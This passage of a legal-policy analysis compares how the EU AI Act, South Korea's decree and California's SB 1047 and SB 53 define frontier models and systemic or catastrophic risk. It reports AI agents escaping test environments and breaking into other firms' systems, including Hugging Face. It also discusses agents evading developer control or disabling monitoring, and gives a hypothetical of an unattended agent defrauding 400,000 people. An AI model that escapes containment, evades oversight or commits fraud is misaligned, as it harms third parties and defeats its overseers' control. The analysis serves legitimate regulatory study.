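The total is 2.8 × 10^24, more than twice what the developer would report if it counted only its own training run. It is still well below 10^25 because the sum excludes the large model's original training. A small model that has learned a great deal from a large one can therefore avoid the presumption, and the Commission would then have to rely on the model's capabilities or on designation.

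The guidelines also deal with companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the test as indicative. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, makes a convenient example:

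one-third of 3.8 × 10^25 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 operations

A bank that fine-tunes all of the model's 405 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 operations

That is about one five-hundredth of the threshold, so the bank does not become a provider of the model. To become one, it would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. A company that did so would take on the duties for a model with systemic risk, because the original model's training compute is already above 10^25 floating-point operations.

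The test protects ordinary business users, who would otherwise have to evaluate a giant model after training it on something as minor as their product names. But the amount of compute used in a modification is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals to help with weapons could take far less compute than the bank used, so whoever did it would not become a provider. The fraction also produces odd results. A firm that adds 1.2 × 10^23 operations to a small model trained with 3 × 10^23 becomes a provider, while a firm that adds 10^25 to Llama 3.1 405B, over eighty times as much, does not.

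### How the Code of Practice names the risks

"Systemic risk" as Article 3 defines it is too abstract for an engineer to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes it more concrete. Hacker and colleagues describe how its first appendix proceeds. It begins with five broad types of risk, taken from the Act: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It repeats the essential features of the statutory definition and adds characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. The appendix ends with a list of four "specified systemic risks":

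- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must address all four. They must also look for other systemic risks through a structured process that starts from the five broad types, so a provider could still conclude that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, for example. Hacker and colleagues doubt that many providers will, because the Code emphasizes the four named risks. They call the list a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention for harms to fundamental rights. Such harms may be more likely in the near term, but giving them equal attention would make a provider's costs harder to predict.

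The Code is voluntary. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls it a compliance mechanism for Articles 53 and 55, which set the duties for general-purpose models and for those with systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories get a presumption of conformity with the parts of the Act that the Code covers. This seems slightly overstated, because Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards and, until those exist, lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same statutory duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

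The list therefore has considerable practical force, although it is not part of the statute and no legislature voted on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, so the four headings are their working definition of systemic risk.

### The dispute over "most advanced" and "Union market"

Hacker and colleagues object that the Act confuses which risks are systemic with which models should be subject to extra duties. In finance, where the term comes from, a systemic risk is one that can bring down a whole system, usually because one institution's failure spreads to others. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to what a single highly capable model can do. But an older model used in hundreds of hiring or lending products could also cause widespread harm, and so could several mediocre models that fail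 in the same way at the same time.

The trouble comes from the word "specific". A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues examine three ways to read this:

- If the whole category of risk has to be specific to the best models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- If the capability merely has to be present in the best models, nearly everything qualifies, including false statements and bias, because the best models also generate text.
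- If the level of risk has to be significantly higher in the best models, the definition covers the dangers to which those models add something.

The authors would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails because it fits both the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity and the Commission's guidelines.

The EU's definition of systemic risk covers only the danger that a frontier model adds to what already exists. Suppose an older model, free for anyone to download, gives a novice a 4 per cent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. If a new model raises that chance to 20 per cent, the risk is specific to the new model's capabilities. If the new model raises it only to 5 per cent, the risk is probably not systemic. The same would be true of a rise from 60 to 61 per cent, although a 60 per cent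 chance is alarming.

Because the definition is relative, it can also drop an older model once better ones arrive, even though the model's users and dangers haven't changed. When many models perform about equally well, it is unclear which are the most advanced. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, avoids these problems by counting users. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess its systemic risks whether or not a more advanced platform exists.

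The words "Union market" are also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, they cover only commercial effects. If a model helped someone poison a town's water supply and 200 people died, the effect on trade across the EU might be small. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal order that includes the protection of fundamental rights, so serious harm to those rights is itself an impact on the market. They admit that the wording doesn't settle the question. In published answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact, and does not mention the market.

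There is a reasonable case for keeping the focus on advanced models. Duties on a model's developer are most useful where the developer's choices change the danger, and they achieve little where anyone can get the same help from a model that is already available. The focus also spares smaller companies. Other rules deal with many of the harms that concern Hacker and colleagues. Their leading example of harm from models behind the frontier is software that makes fake nude images of real people. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, banned AI that generates intimate imagery without consent, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The phrase "Union market" also has a legal function, because the EU adopted the Act under its power to harmonise the internal market.

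These arguments justify limiting who bears the duties, but they don't require the Act to define the risk itself by reference to the best models. Hacker and colleagues accept a narrow scope for the same reasons. They propose defining systemic risk so that it covers any model, and separately listing thresholds, based on compute, benchmarks, release date or company size, for the models whose developers have to manage it. That seems right, and it would change little for the regulator, since the four risks in the Code would still apply to the same companies. An old but widely used model would no longer fall outside the definition of systemic risk.

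### Who can change 10^25

The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts when changes are necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Delegated acts are secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, although better algorithms would justify a lower threshold and more efficient hardware a higher one.

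The Commission may amend the thresholds, "supplement benchmarks and indicators", and rewrite the designation criteria in Annex XIII. It could add a benchmark score alongside compute, but nothing in the text clearly allows it to abolish the compute presumption.

The Commission had not used this power to change the threshold by late July 2026, when the consolidated text still read 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. In February 2026, an internal note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk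 criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

The longer the 10^25 threshold stays unchanged, the less closely it matches the definition it is meant to implement. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, which now use far more compute than the leading models of 2023, when the threshold originated. A model just over 10^25 in 2026 is unlikely to match them. The Act still presumes that it does, so its provider must notify the Commission and argue for an "exceptional" release from the systemic-risk category. If most of the models covered by the presumption deserve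 that release, it is no longer exceptional.

Ansari attributes to Erben and colleagues a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and add a periodic review. The change would benefit the French company Mistral, which Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) place below 10^26 in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, based on published estimates of its training compute. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it shows why a revision that looks technical can be hard to separate from industrial policy.

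### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

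Neither set of questions covered which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission took that as settled in its security questions, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the duty to use outside experts comes with a very capable model. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November about agents that had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

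There is a dispute over when the Act begins to apply to a model. Some lawyers say it does not apply to models still in testing, because Article 3 excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not cover the test phase, but begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

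The official's position is hard to defend under Article 3, which says that a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a server affects someone in the market, but no company has supplied the model by that act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another theory, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would be easiest to defend if the agents ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe, because the research exclusion covers only the time before a model reaches the market. According to Bloomberg, the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January 2027. The Commission's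 spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean. This is a fair criticism of safety testing, where a provider largely chooses when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result. But it overstates providers' influence over classification, since the Commission can designate models, reject rebuttals, move the threshold and rewrite the criteria.

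### South Korea: the number in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a much shorter chain of definitions. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The statute contains neither a compute figure nor an equivalent of "high-impact capabilities". The government can change the compute threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the National Assembly.

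The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a system must also meet two other conditions. It must use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no system, Korean or foreign, that met all three conditions.

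Passing the compute threshold is therefore enough to trigger the presumption in the EU, but it is only the first of three requirements in South Korea. An EU provider that wants to leave the class has to produce the evidence, while a company that passes South Korea's threshold can still argue that its system isn't the most advanced or that its risks aren't serious enough. The EU can also include a dangerous model below its threshold, such as one trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, whereas South Korea's Article 32 cannot cover that model unless the government lowers the threshold for everyone.

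The additional conditions also require the kind of judgement that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid. A developer can calculate its compute, but it needs the ministry's view to know whether its technology counts as the most advanced. Article 32 mentions only compute. The executive added the two conditions that require judgement, and they may well explain why no system qualified.

The Korean duty is still unusual because it is binding law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and precise definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they had little effect.

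## California: from "covered model" to "catastrophic risk"

California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills by State Senator Scott Wiener in two years. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Both bills start from the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but they add different conditions to it and describe the dangers differently.

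### From "or" to "and" in SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". Under the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, a model was covered if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations. It was also covered if its developer had used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks of general performance.

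The second route tied the law to a level of ability because training methods improve. A developer that reached that level with less compute would still have been covered. But in 2024 nobody knew of a model above 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to compare their own models with a hypothetical one. The level would also have stayed the same as in 2024 while ordinary models improved, so after some years the law might have covered models that a university could afford to train.

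Companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a cost threshold. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud-computing prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was covered only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

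Three invented models from 2028 show the difference. They assume that cloud computing has become cheaper and that the compute threshold is still 10^26.

| Model | Training compute | Cost | Performance | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 | $12 million | Equals a 2024 model trained with just over 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Better than that | Covered | Not covered |
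| C | 5 × 10^26 | $150 million | Better still | Covered | Covered |

The May version joined its conditions with "or", which could only add models to the definition. This guarded against underinclusiveness, where capable models such as Model A are left out because they were trained efficiently. The final version used "and", which could only remove models, to guard against overinclusiveness, where cheap computing brings in small developers such as the maker of Model B. The amendment made no practical difference in 2024, because any training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. At the prices in the table, however, the cost condition sets the threshold, exempting models trained with less than about 3.3 × 10^26 operations.

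From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold. According to the Legislature's summary of the bill, it would have issued new regulations every year. The $100 million cost threshold would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could have exempted more models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have achieved little. If the agency had cut it to 3 × 10^25 to reach Model A, that model would still have been exempt because it cost only $12 million.

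The final text of SB 1047 defined "critical harm" by four kinds of event that a covered model caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
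- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not set a number for "mass casualties", and its last item left courts to decide what was comparable. SB 53 later set a number and dropped that item.

### The veto and the experts' report

In his veto message, which *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) quotes at length, Newsom criticised the bill's scope as both too narrow and too broad. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could "give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

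Newsom's point about small models was sound. The 2023 order had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had none. Restoring the May version would not have helped, because its second route to coverage measured general performance, on which a specialised biology model would have scored badly. But SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same gap. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. A defender of the governor could answer that a disclosure law promises less than SB 1047 did, so it is less likely to create false confidence.

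After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting from a policy's purpose, without choosing a threshold themselves. They suggested judging each measure by three qualities: how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does well on the first, unlike the number of users. The group thought no single threshold would suit every policy, because policies have different aims, and it pointed to the EU's Annex XIII as a way to let a regulator consider other evidence. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, highlights two measures that the report favoured adding to model size: evaluations of risk and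 a model's "downstream footprint", meaning how widely people use it and the products built on it.

The report also cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how a small firm can build an influential and risky model. A revenue test can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

One detail in the report's introduction shows how far the ordinary meaning of "frontier" had already moved from 10^26. Its list of leading frontier models in March 2025 includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. By the usual estimate, a model of that size would need this many training tokens to reach the threshold:

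10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14, or 520 trillion

That is more than thirty times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. California's advisers placed QwQ-32B at the frontier, but its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it would not be a frontier model under the law that followed their report three months later.

### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training and later modifications together took more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

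A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether an unfinished model is already a frontier model. The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a run that has reached 6 × 10^25 hasn't met that definition. But the phrase "initiated the training of" makes sense only if the term can describe a model still in training. Counting unfinished models seems the better reading, and it matters because the most serious duties apply only to frontier models.

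A startup that spends 10^24 operations adapting another company's model, originally trained with 3 × 10^26, ends up with a frontier model because the total includes the original run. But the startup is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use 10^26 operations. The business groups CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that the bill did not cover such cases in enough detail. They wanted it to state that the original developer has no duties for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. The Legislature did not add that statement, so whether the original developer has duties for such a model depends on how much its conduct contributed to the harm.

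The main safety duties fall on large frontier developers, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Other frontier developers must publish a short transparency report covering details such as the release date and the languages a model supports. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. If a smaller developer ignored its duties, the Attorney General would have to seek a remedy under another law.

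Anthropic supported the bill partly because it left smaller companies alone. The company also preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that a legal duty would stop developers from cutting back their safety programmes to compete. The three business groups argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and quoted the California Report's warning about DeepSeek. Their criticism of the framework duties was fair, but they overlooked the basic duties that a small developer has as soon as it trains a frontier model. New York and Illinois have also considered company thresholds.

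### How the risk definition changed in 2025

Legislators finalized the Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" late. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes a draft that worded several phrases differently and listed a model's "dangerous capabilities" in a separate definition. Legislators later merged that definition into the one for "catastrophic risk".

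| Element | July 2025 draft | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding lost equity |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
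| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

The lower casualty figure broadens the definition, but nearly every other change narrows it. Most of the open questions about the enacted text come from the narrowing changes.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must assess, which false statements are illegal and which incidents developers must report. The law does not prohibit a developer from creating such a risk, so the Attorney General can often win a case without proving that one existed. For example, if a company promises in its framework to have an outside test before each release and then skips it, he has to prove only the promise and the omission. He would need to apply the definition if he accused a company of lying about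 a catastrophic risk, or of failing to report one that had caused harm. A company accused of lying has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Foreseeable, material and large

The first requirement is "a foreseeable and material risk". To show that a risk was foreseeable, the Attorney General could use a company's test results, earlier incidents or published research. The Act leaves open whether foreseeability depends on what the company knew or on what a competent developer would have known. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with pathogens would fare better under the first standard.

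"Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the Act sets no minimum probability. A one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people means 10 expected deaths, and an even chance of one that kills 60 means 30. Many safety engineers would regard both risks as serious, but a judge who reads "material" as "reasonably likely" would count only the second as material.

In practice, large developers are the first to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to make that decision. Two companies can set different thresholds for the same danger, and the Act does not specify which is right.

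The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, though the model need not be the only cause. "Storage" covers a developer that secures its model's weights carelessly and lets a thief take them. Experts could disagree over whether a model contributed materially if it only saved a week's work for an attacker who already had stolen passwords and most of the necessary software. The Attorney General would need evidence of what the attacker could have done without the model, which is among the hardest things to establish about AI misuse.

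The harm must then exceed either 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 30 people killed and 25 seriously injured would be enough, though the Act doesn't define a serious injury. Casualties and property damage do not count together, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

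It is not always clear which losses count toward the financial threshold. "Property" includes intangible property, which probably covers stolen funds and trade secrets. It is less certain that it covers income a business never earned. Suppose a cyberattack closed a chain of hospitals for two weeks and cost it $1.2 billion in lost fees, but the chain restored all its machines and data for $50 million. To meet the threshold, the Attorney General would have to argue that the lost fees were a "loss of property". The July wording, "rights in money or property", might have made that argument easier. A fall in the chain's share price would not count, because the Act excludes loss of equity value. Without that exclusion, a modest incident at a large company could meet the threshold just because bad publicity lowered its share price.

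### Do many small losses make a "single incident"?

Suppose a customer tells an agent built on a frontier model to raise money and then leaves it unattended. The agent poses as ten banks, one after another, and over 240 days persuades 400,000 people to send it an average of $3,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. The Act's list includes theft by false pretence without human supervision, and the total is above the $1 billion threshold. Whether the risk of such an operation is catastrophic under the Act depends on whether a court would count the thefts as one incident or several.

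| What counts as one incident | Loss per incident | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim | $3,000 | No |
| Each day | $5 million | No |
| Each bank the agent impersonated | $120 million | No |
| The whole operation | $1.2 billion | Yes |

The Attorney General would argue that the whole operation was a single incident because one agent, following one instruction, used the same method against every victim. He could add that the Act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Insurance disputes offer some support, since courts applying a "per occurrence" limit sometimes count causes instead of losses.

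The developer would reply that 400,000 deceptions over eight months are not a single incident. Its best evidence would be the July draft, which covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". This kind of fraud is almost a textbook example of a scheme, but the Legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct", and American courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature rejected the broader meaning.

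The developer probably has the stronger case, although a court could find that the deletion only removed repetition. The developer's case would be weaker if the agent had found one flaw in one payment company's software and emptied the same 400,000 accounts in a single night, because almost everyone would call that one incident. The same difficulty arises with casualties. If a model gave expert help to three unconnected groups, and each killed 20 people with a chemical weapon, the total would be 60, but no single attack would have killed more than 50.

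The phrase "single incident" affects developers long before anyone loses money. A company that reads it narrowly can leave slow, dispersed fraud out of its framework, however large the expected total loss, because such fraud would not meet the definition of "catastrophic risk."

### The three kinds of conduct

A large enough harm counts only if it arises from an incident in which a frontier model does something on the Act's list. The first item is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Conventional explosives are not on the list. A regulator would have to show how good the help was, probably through testimony from specialists who would be reluctant to describe it in open court. Mediocre advice to thousands of people might be more dangerous than excellent advice to one person, but only the excellent advice clearly fits the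 wording.

The second item covers a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Act does not define a cyberattack. For the other crimes, a court would have to decide how to treat intent, since murder and theft depend partly on the offender's state of mind. It might consider only what the model did, or it might ask whether a human who did the same things with the usual intent would have committed the crime.

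The condition about oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal uses a frontier model to plan an attack on a hospital network, approves each step and kills 120 patients, the model has not acted without human intervention, helped with one of the listed weapons or escaped anyone's control. The definition therefore excludes the harm, although the July draft would have covered it with the words "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Criminal law already applies to the human attacker, but that is a weak defence of the narrower text, because criminal law also applies to a person who uses a biological weapon, and SB 53 still covers a model that helped him. The findings in the bill also mention malicious use of AI for hacking among the Legislature's concerns.

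Borderline cases will depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted. A person who glances at a screen once an hour while an agent makes thousands of attempts to enter a network may not understand what is happening. A developer would want to count this as meaningful oversight, which would take the incident out of the second item, but a regulator would want to call the oversight negligible.

The last item, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", requires no crime or particular motive. It could cover an agent that disables its monitoring, and perhaps one that merely misunderstands an instruction and continues after its user tells it to stop. "Evading" suggests more than a malfunction, but the Act does not specify what more is needed. This item could partly close the gap for cyberattacks, because a model that broke out of a test and attacked a stranger's computers might have evaded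 control even if somebody was watching.

### The exclusions

The Act excludes risks from information already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". This follows the California Report's advice to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. In an example from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a search engine leads someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person in making a new one.

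If a recipe is on a public web page, a model that repeats it adds no catastrophic risk in the Act's sense. The case is less clear if the steps are scattered across forty scientific papers and the model assembles them in the right order, but this exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the facts were public but not in that useful form. The public source must also be something other than a foundation model, so an answer available only from a free, older chatbot doesn't qualify. In the EU, the older chatbot's answer might mean that the new model's risk is not "specific" to the most advanced models.

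Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, including military and intelligence uses. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second definition of "catastrophic risk", which is almost identical to the first but refers to a foundation model instead of a frontier model. A frontier developer might own a small model, trained with 10^24 operations, that is very good at designing toxins. The Act does not require the company to assess that model for catastrophic risk. But it does protect an employee who reports the model, if she is responsible for such safety matters and reasonably believes that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of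 this kind. The whistleblower rules partly address the objection in Newsom's veto message, but only for small models owned by companies that also have a large one.

### Who can change the definitions

The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer", but not "catastrophic risk", by regulation from 2027. The new definition would have had to apply to well-resourced companies at the frontier. If he found that poorer or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the Legislature a proposal rather than cover them by regulation.

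In September legislators removed the power and instead required the California Department of Technology to make annual recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely follow the California Report. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that suits the Act's purposes. According to the committee's analysis, the department may recommend criteria based on capability as well as new numerical thresholds. The statute requires recommendations only on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and no official has a duty to review the 50-person, $1 billion and "single incident" criteria in the definition of "catastrophic risk".

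A reasonable argument for the change is that the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, would otherwise have decided by regulation whom he could sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* considers the definitions still somewhat adaptable because of the annual recommendations. The law firm Orrick goes further in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describing the law as "designed to evolve". Orrick worries that more and more developers will pass the 10^26 threshold as computing gets cheaper, and it sees the annual review as the remedy.

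Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more doubtful. It estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months, so the law would need updating repeatedly. At that rate, by the time the first recommendations are due, a developer could use about 5 × 10^25 operations to match a model that needed 10^26 when Newsom signed the bill. The doubt seems justified, because a recommendation changes nothing until legislators act on it, and the history of the supercomputer controls suggests that this may take years.

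The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the three definitions until June 1, 2026. In early August, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline but no completed report.

### Pressure for change in 2026

In August 2026, after agents running on its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount, so it would add a category of harm well below catastrophic risk. It suggests that even a company subject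 to the law found the existing categories too narrow to cover the break-in.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta's central allegation is that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

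The older laws are useful to Bonta because neither requires a catastrophe, and both allow him to seek court orders and the surrender of profits. Their penalties are much smaller, however. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives a figure of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which may let him include a breach of SB 53 in his case. Unless he does, a court could decide the suit without interpreting any part of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

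Newsom signed two more AI laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). As described there, neither law changes which models or dangers SB 53 covers.

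In September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws and asked four experts for further proposals, which he published on November 18. The experts proposed that the state set safety standards, require independent testing and limit the use of AI to design new AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. They also want officials to be able to order the emergency shutdown of a model if its developer refuses to contain it. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7.

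A shutdown power would make the risk definition far more important than it is under SB 53. Today, a company that wrongly decides a risk is immaterial may leave a paragraph out of a report. If an official could shut down its main product under the same definition, the company would contest every undefined word in court, probably during the emergency. The Legislature could write a separate trigger for shutdowns that sets a lower level of harm and doesn't require a "single incident". It would then have to decide how much evidence an official needs before acting, which the present definition leaves almost entirely to the developer.

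## New York, Illinois and the move to defining the company

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025). That version resembled California's vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53, which California's legislature passed three months later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. On March 27, 2026, she signed a replacement that closely follows SB 53, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

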